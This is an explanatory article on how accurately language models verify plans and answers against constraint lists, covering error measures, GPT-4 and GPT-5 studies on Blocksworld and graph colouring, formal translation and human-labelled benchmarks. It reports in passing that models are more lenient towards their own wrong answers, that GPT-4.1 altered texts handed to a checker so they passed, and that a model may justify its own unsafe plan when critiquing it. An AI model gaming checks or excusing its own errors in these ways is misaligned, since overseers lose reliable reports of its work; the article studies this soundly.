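# How reliable are language models at checking solutions against a list of constraints, and how does sampling temperature affect their verdicts?

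## What does it mean for a language model to check a list of constraints?

A language model is a program that is trained on a very large body of writing and produces text piece by piece. People use these models to write plans, reports and code, and increasingly to check them. Someone gives the model a piece of work and a list of requirements, and asks whether the work meets them. A model used this way is a *verifier*, also called a judge, grader or critic in some studies. The work is the *candidate*, each requirement is a *constraint*, and the verifier's answer, usually pass or fail, is its *verdict*. A verdict can decide whether a plan goes to a customer or back for rewriting.

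Suppose a travel company has one model plan a two-day trip for a couple and a second model check the plan against five constraints. The trip must cost at most £400, every visit must fall within opening hours, no journey between stops may take more than 45 minutes, every restaurant must serve a vegan main course, and the message sent with the plan must be polite. The trip costs £372, its longest journey takes 35 minutes, both restaurants serve a vegan main course, and the message is polite. But the plan has the couple arrive at a castle at 16:30 on the second day for a one-hour visit, and the castle closes at 17:00.

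The verifier's input consists of an instruction, the plan, the numbered constraints and whatever facts the check needs, such as prices and opening hours. Research prompts look much the same. Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *MCJudgeBench*, a benchmark of 653 constraints with labels from human annotators, told each verifier to judge every constraint independently, to assume no missing information, and to give no credit for fluent writing where the candidate breaks a constraint. The prompt in *CIFE* (2025), a benchmark for instructions about code, asks for the constraint, a reason and a true-or-false answer on each item. In roughly that format, a correct output for the trip is:

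| Constraint | Reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Costs at most £400 | The items add up to £372 | Pass |
| Visits within opening hours | The castle visit runs to 17:30; the castle closes at 17:00 | Fail |
| No journey over 45 minutes | The longest takes 35 minutes | Pass |
| Vegan main course at every restaurant | Both menus list one | Pass |
| Polite covering message | The greeting and wording are courteous | Pass |

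### From five verdicts to one

The usual way to combine these verdicts is to pass a solution only if it meets every constraint. *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes this rule in TravelPlanner, a benchmark of travel requests in which a plan must meet all 13 constraints. The seaside trip fails under this rule, although four of its five verdicts are passes.

When a plan must pass every check to be accepted, small errors add up. If a verifier wrongly fails 5% of the constraints a plan meets, and its errors are independent, a faultless plan passes five checks with probability 0.95⁵, about 0.77. It passes thirteen with probability 0.95¹³, about 0.51, so the verifier would reject about half of the faultless plans. One model reading one text will probably make related mistakes rather than independent ones, but more checks still mean more faultless plans rejected.

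The combined verdict can also be right for the wrong reason. If the verifier misses the problem with the castle but wrongly calculates that the trip is over budget, it still rejects the trip, and the planner gets an instruction to save money. Detecting this kind of error requires a label for each constraint.

Other rules are possible. *VerIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives one score of 0 or 1 to the constraints that a program checks and another to those that a model judges, then averages or multiplies the two. Multiplying keeps the all-or-nothing rule, while averaging would give the trip half marks, because the group with the opening hours fails and the group with the polite tone passes. In *PlanGEN* (Parmar, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the verifier reads the plan with its constraints, writes feedback, and returns a single score from −100 to 100, with a threshold such as 95 for acceptance.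 *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) translates the instruction into a logical formula, which can express conditional requirements, such as that a plan with a boat trip must also include an indoor alternative.

### Constraints for programs and constraints for judgement

A program can test the first three constraints of the trip by adding up prices, comparing visiting times with opening hours, and looking up journey times. No such procedure exists for politeness. For the vegan requirement, a program can look up the answer if the restaurant data has a field for vegan dishes, but if the only source is a menu in prose, a person or a language model has to read it.

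Papers use several names for this division, and they use *hard* and *soft* in two different senses. Su and colleagues call the two kinds *logic* and *semantic* constraints. In *VerIF*, *hard* constraints are those that simple rules can check, such as length, format and keywords, and *soft* ones require an understanding of meaning. But Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, a planning system for ordinary users, use *hard* for rules that a plan must never break and *soft* for preferences that allow some flexibility. Courtesy could be soft in the first sense and hard in the second, because checking it takes judgement but the travel company may treat it as non-negotiable.

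Some constraints can be checked by a *sound verifier*, a program that is guaranteed never to accept an invalid candidate. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) use such programs in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. To check an arithmetic puzzle whose answer should be 24, their program simplifies the proposed expression and compares the result with 24. To check a graph colouring, it goes through every edge and rejects the colouring if both ends have the same colour. For formal plans, they use the plan validator VAL, which follows the actions in order and confirms that each one is possible when its turn comes and that the last one reaches the goal. These programs are also *complete*, meaning that they accept every valid candidate. The evaluator in *TREK* (2026) similarly checks whole travel itineraries by fixed rules, with no model as judge. These checks are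 only as reliable as their data, so a program with last year's opening hours can approve a visit to a castle that is now closed.

Stechly and colleagues point out that style has no formal definition of correctness that a program could check, so either a model or a person has to judge it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) presents a design based on this distinction, in which programs check correctness and models may check only style and preference.

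In practice, people also use models to check budgets and timetables. Checking these with a program requires someone to write it, and Lee and colleagues explain why the user rarely does. Formal planning tools require specialised languages and a detailed description of the domain, while users often have only partial, high-level expectations. The relevant facts may also be scattered through prose. A single prompt can cover all five of the trip's constraints, including tone, without any programming.

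That convenience comes with lower accuracy on hard constraints. *VerIF* compared the two methods on a task of choosing which of two responses followed its instructions better. When the worse response broke only hard constraints, automatically generated code chose correctly 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, 31.5%. When it broke only soft constraints, the code was correct 13.2% of the time and the model 48.1%. These figures come from choices between two responses, so they are not error rates for single verdicts. Su and colleagues also observed a weakness in simple counting, with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, tending to estimate the number of words in a text instead of counting them.

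A compromise is to have the model write the checking program. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024) reports that, after minor repairs, checkers written by GPT-4-Turbo worked as well as the benchmark's own. Su and colleagues built a system that sorts the constraints, then writes code to check the logic ones and a short prompt to check each semantic one. With GPT-4.1, it reached 95.0% accuracy, compared with 84.1% for a version where the model judged every constraint itself. It still accepted 23 outputs that violated their instructions, because GPT-4.1 altered the text while handing it to the checker, and the altered text met the constraints.

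### Two errors, and a confusing name

A verifier can make two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* is passing a constraint, or a whole candidate, that should fail, such as approving the castle visit. A *false rejection* is failing one that should pass, such as objecting to the £372 budget. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, read through the mistakes of several strong models and found a typical cause of each error. Some verifiers treated partial evidence as full compliance, which would be like passing the vegan constraint after finding one suitable restaurant out of two. Others added their own requirements, which would be like failing the budget constraint because there were no receipts.

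Many papers call these errors *false positives* and *false negatives*, but the meaning of those terms depends on which outcome counts as positive. In planning research, the positive outcome is a valid plan, so *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) calls it a false positive when the verifier deems an invalid plan valid. In work on detecting violations, the positive outcome is a violation. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, false positives are compliant responses that a judge wrongly flagged, and false negatives are violations that it missed. The auditing system in *PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention, and its verifier outputs 1 when a policy is broken. A low false positive rate may therefore mean either that few invalid plans are accepted or that few valid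 ones are flagged. The terms *false acceptance* and *false rejection* avoid this ambiguity.

Error rates also depend on the denominator. In tests by Su and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with an ordinary judging prompt accepted 347 bad outputs and rejected 2 good ones. They report the wrong acceptances as 42.32% of all 820 cases. But only 429 cases contained a violation, so the verifier accepted 81% of the outputs it should have rejected.

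### Scoring a verifier

Imagine that the travel company collects 20 plans with five constraints each, and that a careful person has established the truth about all 100. The plans meet 80 of the constraints and break 20. The verifier's 100 verdicts fall out like this:

| | Verifier passes | Verifier fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan meets the constraint | 76 | 4 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Plan breaks the constraint | 8 (false acceptances) | 12 | 20 |

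*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct, here (76 + 12) / 100, or 88%. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of broken constraints that the verifier marks as met, which is 8 / 20, or 40%, even though accuracy is 88%. The *false rejection rate* is the share of met constraints that it marks as broken, here 4 / 80, or 5%.

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of satisfied constraints that the verifier passes and the share of violated ones that it fails, here (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775. *Discrimination*, or *J*, is one minus the sum of the two error rates, here 1 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.55. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the two measures carry the same information. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, while a verifier with a J of 0 fails satisfied and violated constraints equally often, so its verdicts carry no information.

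The *F1 score* for the violation class is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the verifier's fails that are real violations, here 12 / 16 = 0.75, and *recall* is the share of violations that it catches, here 12 / 20 = 0.60. F1 is therefore 2 × 12 / (2 × 12 + 4 + 8) = 0.67, a calculation that doesn't use the 76 correct passes.

A stricter verifier catches 18 of the 20 violations but wrongly fails 12 of the 80 satisfied constraints, while a worthless one passes everything.

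| Measure | First verifier | Stricter verifier | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| False acceptance rate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| False rejection rate | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.775 | 0.875 | 0.50 |
| J | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| F1, violation class | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.00 |

The first verifier has higher accuracy than the stricter one, and a verifier that approves everything still scores 80%. This happens whenever candidates meet most of their constraints, as they usually do. In *MCJudgeBench*, the annotators found 555 of the 653 constraints fully met, so a judge that always answered yes would score 0.85. Only three of the eleven combinations of model and setting that Lee and colleagues tested there scored higher, and the best reached 0.858. Most of the eleven did detect some violations, but detecting violations counts for little in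 accuracy.

F1 has a different flaw: it depends on the mix of cases and on the choice of positive class. If the first verifier checks a set with only 5 violations in 100 constraints and both of its error rates stay the same, its expected F1 falls from 0.67 to 0.47, while J stays at 0.55. For the GPT-4.1 judge with 347 false acceptances, Su and colleagues report an F1 of 69.1% with compliant outputs as the positive class, but the same verdicts give 32% with violations as the positive class.

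Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for J because it measures how much of a real difference remains in the verifier's verdicts. If planners break a share *x* of their constraints, the first verifier above will mark 0.60*x* + 0.05(1 − *x*) of them as broken, which simplifies to 0.05 + 0.55*x*. A planner that breaks 20% appears to break 16%, and one that breaks 40% appears to break 27%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 11, which is 20 multiplied by J (0.55). In 100,000 simulated comparisons, choosing by balanced accuracy found the best judge for ranking models in 75.2% of cases, against 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1.

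Their argument is about comparing models, though. A company deciding whether to send out a particular plan also has to consider how harmful each kind of error would be, and J gives the two error rates equal weight. If the dietary constraint concerned a severe allergy, a false acceptance could put someone in hospital, while a false rejection would mean rewriting the plan. Collot and colleagues recommend looking at the separate error rates alongside the summary figure, which is sensible for any verifier that decides whether an output is used.

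### Correct is different from consistent

All of these measures concern *correctness*, the match between verdicts and the truth. *Consistency* is whether the verifier returns the same verdict across repeated runs of the same check. A verifier that passes the castle visit in ten runs out of ten is perfectly consistent but always wrong, and it is much less useful than an inconsistent verifier that correctly fails the visit in seven runs out of ten.

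Repeated runs can differ because a model scores the possible next pieces of its answer, called tokens, and usually draws one at random based on those scores. *Temperature* is a setting that divides the scores before each draw. The higher the temperature, the more likely the model is to draw a token other than the top-scored one, which may give the opposite verdict.

*MCJudgeBench* separately measures correctness at temperature 0 and inconsistency over five runs at temperature 1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, was the most consistent judge when it answered without first writing out its reasoning. Its label changed across the five runs on 2.94% of constraints, and its accuracy was 0.822. With reasoning switched on, its accuracy rose to 0.848, but its label changed on 14.09% of constraints.

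## How often do language models accept bad plans or reject good ones?

The cleanest tests of a verifier use formal problems, where a program can check whether each candidate solution is valid. In 2023 and 2024, GPT-4 made so many errors on some of these problems that its verdicts were worthless, but by 2025 GPT-5 made almost none on a benchmark of plans. Most of the early evidence comes from four problems.

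*Blocksworld* is a planning problem about stacking blocks. The planner has one hand and four actions: pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, or unstack it. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the planner can take it. For example, the planner can pick up a block only if its hand is empty and nothing is on top of the block. Suppose a red block sits on a blue one, and the goal is to have blue on top of red. A plan that starts by picking up the blue block is invalid because the red one is on top of it. A valid plan first unstacks the red block and puts it on the table.

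*Mystery Blocksworld* is Blocksworld with the words changed. Holding a block is called "pain", and putting it down is called "succumb". The rules are identical, so a planning program can solve both versions equally easily, but a language model can no longer use what it learned about blocks in training.

In *graph colouring*, the solver gets a set of points (vertices) and a list of the lines between them (edges). It must give every vertex one of a few colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In *Game of 24*, the solver gets four numbers and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each once and equals 24. For 1, 1, 4 and 6, one answer is 4 × 6 × 1 × 1.

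### GPT-4's error rates

In October 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, write plans for 100 Blocksworld problems and check its own work. When GPT-4 rejected a plan, it used its own feedback to try again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then compared GPT-4's verdict on each final plan with that of the validator VAL. GPT-4 accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected only 1 of the 55 valid ones.

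In February 2024, Stechly and colleagues, from the same university group, tested GPT-4 on all four problems, using candidate solutions mostly prepared in advance. For graph colouring, they took 100 small graphs and used five colourings of each: a correct one, one with a single edge whose ends shared a colour, one with too many colours, a random one, and one generated by GPT-4. The sets for the other problems had a similar mix. J, the measure of discrimination, is calculated from the two error rates.

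| Study and problem | Invalid candidates accepted | Valid candidates rejected | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valmeekam and colleagues, Blocksworld | 38 of 45 (84%) | 1 of 55 (2%) | 61.0% | 0.14 |
| Stechly and colleagues, Game of 24 | 320 of 3,071 (10%) | 213 of 1,029 (21%) | 87.0% | 0.69 |
| Stechly and colleagues, Blocksworld | 64 of 345 (19%) | 24 of 155 (15%) | 82.4% | 0.66 |
| Stechly and colleagues, graph colouring | 25 of 382 (7%) | 113 of 118 (96%) | 72.4% | −0.02 |
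| Stechly and colleagues, Mystery Blocksworld | 2 of 397 (0.5%) | 100 of 103 (97%) | 79.6% | 0.02 |

Stechly and colleagues report a Blocksworld accuracy of 71.8%, but the accuracy calculated from the error counts is 82.4%, so the error rates are safer to rely on.

On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 4% of the correct colourings and 7% of the incorrect ones, so its acceptance was no evidence that a colouring was correct. Its accuracy was 72.4%. Rejecting all 500 colourings would have been 76.4% accurate, because 382 of them were incorrect. On Mystery Blocksworld, rejecting every plan would have been 79.4% accurate, almost exactly the same as GPT-4.

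### Why GPT-4 accepted too much in one study and rejected too much in the other

The results differ partly because the studies used different problems. The extreme rejection rates come from graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, which Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test. But false acceptance rates also differed on ordinary Blocksworld, at 84% in one study and 19% in the other.

Much of that gap probably comes from the way the 2023 study counted verdicts. Its loop stopped as soon as GPT-4 accepted a plan, and the table included only the last verdict for each problem, so a rejection counted only if it came in the final allowed round. The loop took an average of 3.48 rounds per problem, or about 348 verdicts in total, of which the table contains 100. Nearly all of the other 248 must have been rejections. If all of those rejected plans were invalid, GPT-4 wrongly accepted 38 of about 293 invalid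 plans, or 13%. If many of them were valid, its false rejection rate was far higher than 2%. The 84% is accurate for the invalid plans left at the end of the loop, but it is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would accept an invalid plan the first time it checked one.

The false acceptance rate also depends on which invalid plans the model checks, and it falls when they are easy to reject. Stechly and colleagues included 100 random Blocksworld plans, and GPT-4 rejected all of them. It also rejected 98 of 100 plans whose actions were all possible but which failed to reach the goal. Among plans it had written itself, GPT-4 accepted 17 of the 45 invalid ones (38%) and rejected 2 of the 55 valid ones (4%). So even in the 2024 study, it wrongly accepted plans more often than it wrongly rejected them when it judged its own work. It rejected valid plans from elsewhere more often (22 of 100), but this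 comparison isn't quite fair, because the problems GPT-4 could solve were probably the easier ones.

A larger experiment supports the idea that models are lenient with their own mistakes. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models from several families solve problems and check their own and one another's answers. The nine benchmarks included Sudoku and a logic problem called 3SAT, both of which have rules that a program can check. Among 21 models given further training after the initial stage, the better solvers were more accurate verifiers overall and slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. But they were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

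Recent reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, benefit little from self-checking. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because the models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family, against 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. A model that misses an error while solving may well miss it again on a second check.

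The two GPT-4 studies also used different prompts and versions of the model, and the effects of these differences are hard to separate. Valmeekam and colleagues let GPT-4 give feedback in any form. Stechly and colleagues' prompt for their breakdown of Blocksworld results by type of plan required GPT-4 to name the first impossible action and its unmet preconditions, or the goals that the plan missed. That breakdown includes 55 valid and 45 invalid GPT-4 plans, the same split as in the 2023 table, so they may be the same plans. If they are, the new prompt, a newer version of GPT-4, or both cut the false acceptances from 38 to 17.

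### Invented edges and missed preconditions

When GPT-4 rejected a correct colouring, its explanation typically cited a nonexistent edge between two vertices of the same colour. Stechly and colleagues found invented edges in its verdicts on 72 of the 100 prepared correct colourings. It also misstated the colours of vertices, though less often. The prompt may have encouraged these errors. GPT-4's instructions were to reply with a fixed sentence if the colouring was correct, and otherwise to list the same-coloured vertices that shared an edge, so it could not go through the edges before giving its verdict.

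Invented edges were rarer for random colourings, appearing in 26 of 100. A random colouring has so many bad edges that a guess will often hit a real one, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean better checking.

On Blocksworld, GPT-4 often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. It rejected 70 of 100 plans that contained an impossible action, but correctly identified the action and its unmet preconditions in only 8. It rejected 98 of the 100 plans that missed the goal, but recognised that as the problem in only 12. For the rest, it presumably objected to actions that were possible. These explanations suggest that much of the 98% rejection rate came from a general tendency to find fault rather than from detecting the actual error.

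In Game of 24, GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right value for an expression and still rejected it. Of the expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% but accepted only 79.1%. Arithmetic mistakes affected its verdicts less when the expression was incorrect. For expressions with one wrong operation, GPT-4 calculated the correct value only 47.5% of the time but rejected 92.1% of them, because almost any wrong total also differs from 24.

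The first reasoning models still invented edges. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, gave several of them graphs with eight vertices and asked whether four colours were enough. This is a solving task, so its error rates don't carry over to checking, but the mistake is closely related. Nearly every model erred mostly by saying that no colouring existed when one did. On ordinary maths prompts, DeepSeek-R1 made 39 such errors, 33 of which included invented edges that would have made the answer correct if they were real. For Grok 3 Mini at a low-effort setting, the figure was only 17 of 143, so invented edges were far from the only cause.

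The models most often invented an edge between the last two vertices in the numbering, even though the graphs were random. When the prompt described friendships between people named in alphabetical order, the most common false friendship was between George and Heather, again the last two. More reasoning reduced the errors sharply. At their highest effort settings, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no errors in 2,500 attempts at the maths version. In the version about friends, o3-mini made 2 errors and Grok 3 Mini made 5.

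Language models also give bad verdicts because they make mistakes about time and arithmetic. Nguyen's *VerAct* (2026) studied agents that must respect limits such as a maximum dose of medicine or a financial threshold. Performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the failures to "temporal confusion" and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. "Temporal confusion" seems to mean mistakes about when a condition holds, such as treating a prerequisite as complete before the agent has done it. The 41% measures the whole agent's performance, so it isn't a false acceptance or false rejection rate.

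### Checking one action at a time

A validator such as VAL avoids these mistakes by keeping an explicit record of the state of the world. A model can imitate this in writing, and the simplest way to encourage that is to ask it to reason step by step before giving a verdict. Stechly and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, and the benefit depended heavily on the problem. On Game of 24, false acceptances fell to 0.2% and false rejections to 4.3%, which raised J from 0.69 to 0.96, but GPT-4 produced 17 times as much output. On graph colouring, J rose from −0.02 to 0.29, but GPT-4 still rejected 60% of the correct colourings. On Mystery Blocksworld, it still rejected about 73% of the valid plans.

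On ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 became stricter but only slightly better at telling good plans from bad ones. False acceptances fell from 19% to 8%, but false rejections rose from 15% to 24%, and J rose only from 0.66 to 0.69.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, give the verifier more specific instructions. Their prompt starts with the formal definition of every action, including its preconditions and effects. For each action in the plan, the model must then:

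1. find the action and its preconditions in the definition;
2. check whether the preconditions hold;
3. apply the action and write out the resulting state.

The prompt forbids skipping steps, and the model must end with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or it doesn't reach the goal.

One of their examples shows why the written state is useful. A plan stacks block 3 on block 2 in its sixth step, then tries to pick up block 2 in its ninth. The error isn't visible in the ninth step alone, but the model has recorded that block 3 is on top of block 2, so it finds that the precondition fails and rejects the plan.

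Bohnet and colleagues removed the instructions one after another to find out which ones mattered. They tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks. The model wrote a plan, checked it, and revised it for up to ten rounds. About 56% of its first plans were correct.

| Instructions in the checking prompt | Correct plans at the end | Model calls |
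|---|---|---|
| Action definitions, three steps, "verify each action" | 79.5% | 6,100 |
| No action definitions | 74.4% | 5,800 |
| No definitions or three steps | 64.0% | 4,100 |
| None of these, only a request to reason step by step | 57.5% | 3,400 |

These percentages measure the correctness of the plans rather than the verdicts, but the number of calls gives a rough count of the plans the verifier rejected. Every problem needs at least one call to write a plan and one to check it, and each further round needs two more. With the full prompt, the model rejected roughly 2,050 plans across the 1,000 problems. With the barest prompt, it rejected roughly 700 and finished with only slightly more correct plans than it started with. The most likely explanation is that, without detailed instructions, the model approved invalid plans that it would otherwise have caught.

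Bohnet and colleagues plot the verifier's errors without giving exact rates, but false acceptances were the main error and false rejections were very rare. Their other figures set an upper limit on the false acceptance rate. With the full prompt, 443 first plans were wrong. If the model accepted a wrong plan, the loop stopped and that plan became the final one. Only 205 final plans were wrong, so the model accepted at most 46% of the wrong first plans. The true share was probably lower, since some of the 205 will have come from later rounds, but this limit doesn't rule out a serious problem with false acceptance.

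The newer model can't account for the whole improvement over the GPT-4 studies, because the prompt and the language of the problem also made a large difference when the model stayed the same. Bohnet and colleagues ran Gemini 1.5 Pro with the templates of Stechly and colleagues, on problems with three to five blocks. When the problems were in ordinary English and the model didn't reason step by step, self-checking raised the share of correct plans only from 18.5% to 19.2%. When the problems were in PDDL, a formal planning language, and the model reasoned step by step, the share rose from 39.2% to 65.0%.

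### Translating the plan for a model checker

A language model can translate a plan into a form that a program can check, instead of judging the plan itself. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with asking the model for a direct verdict, using plans from the benchmark PlanBench. In the original task, models had to explain why a plan fails, but the study simplified this to a choice between valid and invalid.

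In the translation method, a language model reads the problem and plan in English and writes a description for NuSMV, a *model checker*, or program that examines how a system can behave over time. The description has a true-or-false variable with a starting value for every fact, such as whether a block is clear. It also includes each action's preconditions and its effects on the facts. A separate variable tracks the current step of the plan so that the actions happen in order. The language model also writes the goal as a formula in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for claims about time, usually as the claim that the goal will eventually be true. NuSMV then checks whether the description satisfies the formula.

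Ramani and colleagues tested GPT-4o at temperature 0 and GPT-5, which has no temperature setting, at low reasoning effort. Their figures for precision, recall and the share of plans judged valid imply the following error rates:

| Model and method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 3% | 32% | 0.65 | 0% |
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.99 | 0% |
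| GPT-4o, translation | 40% | 54% | 0.06 | 34.6% |
| GPT-5, translation | 0.7% | 7% | 0.93 | 6.9% |

The last column counts translations that NuSMV couldn't process, usually because the language model had made a mistake in the notation. The error rates leave these cases out, which makes the translation method look more reliable than it is. Counting them as failures lowers GPT-5's accuracy from 95.9% to about 89%, and GPT-4o's from 52.1% to about 34%.

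GPT-4o's direct verdicts were moderately useful, but it often rejected valid plans. Its translations were so poor that the verdicts based on them were almost uninformative, even though the final check was formal. GPT-5 translated much better, but its direct verdicts were more accurate still and took about a third of the time. Their error rates are consistent with one false acceptance and one false rejection among about 500 plans. With so few errors, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the improvement over GPT-4o is far too large to be due to chance.

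Ramani and colleagues still favour translation, because a direct verdict comes with no formal guarantee. But the guarantee covers only the translated plan. If the model leaves out a precondition, NuSMV will correctly approve a description of the wrong problem. Ramani and colleagues found cases where GPT-5's translation passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error when it altered texts in the tests by Su and colleagues. However, a person can inspect the formal description and find the missing precondition, which is much harder to do with a bare verdict.

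### Do the older error rates still apply?

PlanBench problems are short and fully specified, so GPT-5's result on them doesn't show that models can reliably check plans of other kinds. Models from 2024 did poorly at checking more practical plans. *Systematic Analysis of LLM Contributions to Planning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) asked models whether timetables gave every class a large enough room with no clashes. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V2.5 were right between 51% and 58% of the time. On travel plans, half of which were valid, GPT-4o scored 45.5% and DeepSeek 48.9%, no better than chance. Both models scored above 80% on fitness plans, which have fewer overlapping constraints.

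In the timetable test, the models also judged whether a workable timetable used the rooms efficiently enough. On the hardest set, Claude was right in 97% of cases and GPT-4o in 3%. Scores this far apart suggest that each model gave nearly the same answer every time, and that Claude's answer happened to be correct in most cases. Li and colleagues don't report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, so their figures can't confirm this.

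Models have since become much better at writing plans. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, compared with 234 for the strongest conventional planning program. GPT-3.5 had solved none. Renaming everything in the tasks lowered Gemini's score, but the model stayed competitive. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini-3-flash averaged a 97% success rate on four PlanBench datasets, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4 had solved 4% of the Mystery problems in the study by Stechly and colleagues.

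A model that writes long valid plans must somehow keep track of preconditions, and checking a plan requires the same skill, so such a model is unlikely to still reject 97% of valid Mystery plans. But a model that plans well can still be lenient towards its own errors, as the results of Lu and colleagues show. The improvement also isn't uniform. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that four models ignored preconditions and missed the goal in most cases, on problems needing between 2 and 30 actions. Agents that could inspect the current state often acted without checking it. The paper recommends adding a validator to block impossible actions.

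There appears to be no 2026 study that gives current reasoning models complete formal plans, uses a validator to label the plans, and reports both error rates. The GPT-4 rates from 2023 and 2024 and GPT-5's near-perfect score on a single benchmark may therefore not hold for current models. A 2026 survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, cites one system in which a model's critiques reached up to 90% recall and 100% precision. It also warns that a model may justify its own unsafe plan when asked to critique it.

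The closest recent test concerns single actions. In *As Expected?* (2026), a model predicts what an action will do, and a verifier compares the prediction with what happened. The paper tested Qwen3.6-Flash as the verifier on 300 hand-labelled cases, using actions that the same model had taken. The verifier judged 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) and 44 of 68 hard cases (65%) correctly. In the hard cases, it had to interpret how objects had changed or moved in relation to one another.

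## How well do they find violations in written answers and agent records?

Validators can't check whether a report explains its reasoning or a slide follows a bank's house style. To test verifiers on such constraints, researchers have people label each one as met or broken, then compare the model's verdicts with the labels. In benchmarks from 2026, the best models come close to human annotators, but many verifiers still accept a large share of violations.

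### Where the labels come from

Lee and colleagues built *MCJudgeBench* from short answers to 141 instructions. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the answers, because a stronger one would have met nearly every constraint. One instruction was to write two sentences without the letter "e". The second sentence of the answer was "A fox hops near a lone tree", which has an "e" in three words. Annotators labeled each constraint *yes*, *partial* or *no*.

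Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,011 answers from 16 models to 842 instructions for *IF-RewardBench*. Some instructions span several turns of a conversation, and others come with a *system prompt*, a set of standing instructions that takes priority over the user's requests.

Two more benchmarks cover the work of *agents*, models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. RuVerBench, from Peng and colleagues, has 1,615 constraints on research reports and 843 on the records of coding agents. A record contains every message, command and result, and averages about 49,000 tokens, compared with 7,000 for a report. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces BankerVerifierBench, built from 24 investment-banking tasks with between 67 and 128 constraints each. Agents produced spreadsheets, presentations and documents for these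 tasks.

| Benchmark | What the verifier checks | Labellers | Agreement (κ) | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCJudgeBench | 653 constraints on short answers | Three annotators | 0.88 | 85% |
| IF-RewardBench | About five constraints on each of 6,011 answers | Two annotators per answer, or a script | 0.67 | 75% |
| RuVerBench, reports | 1,615 constraints | Two separate groups | 0.81 (both parts) | 39% |
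| RuVerBench, coding | 843 constraints | Two separate groups | 0.81 (both parts) | 83% |
| BankerVerifierBench | 2,464 constraints on office files | Two investment bankers | 0.82 | 66% |

*Cohen's kappa* (κ) measures how much more often two labellers agree than they would by chance. It equals (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of constraints on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. The two bankers agreed on 92.1% of constraints. If each had passed 66.3% at random, they would have agreed on 0.663² + 0.337², or about 55.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.921 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.82. The MCJudgeBench figure is a version of the same measure for three people.

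The labels are good but imperfect. MCJudgeBench's κ covers only the tenth of the instructions that all three annotators labelled. In IF-RewardBench, κ rose from 0.67 to 0.87 in a later check, but the annotators could then see the earlier labels, so 0.67 is a better guide to how often people agree independently. In RuVerBench, the two groups disagreed on nearly 10% of constraints, even though Peng and colleagues had already removed the ambiguous ones. The researchers rechecked every disagreement before settling the label, as a senior reviewer did for the bankers. A verifier will still be marked wrong on some cases where careful people disagree.

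*RubricEval* (2026) has 3,486 labelled constraints, more than RuVerBench, on answers from a range of real models. Peng and colleagues point out that it focuses on short chats and has limited human annotation.

### Violations are harder to judge than compliance

On MCJudgeBench, always answering *yes* is almost as accurate as the best judge, so Lee and colleagues also report *macro-F1*, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for *yes*, *partial* and *no*. This gives the 33 *partial* constraints as much total weight as the 555 *yes* ones. Always answering *yes* gets a macro-F1 of 0.31, because its F1 is 0.92 for *yes* and zero for the other two labels.

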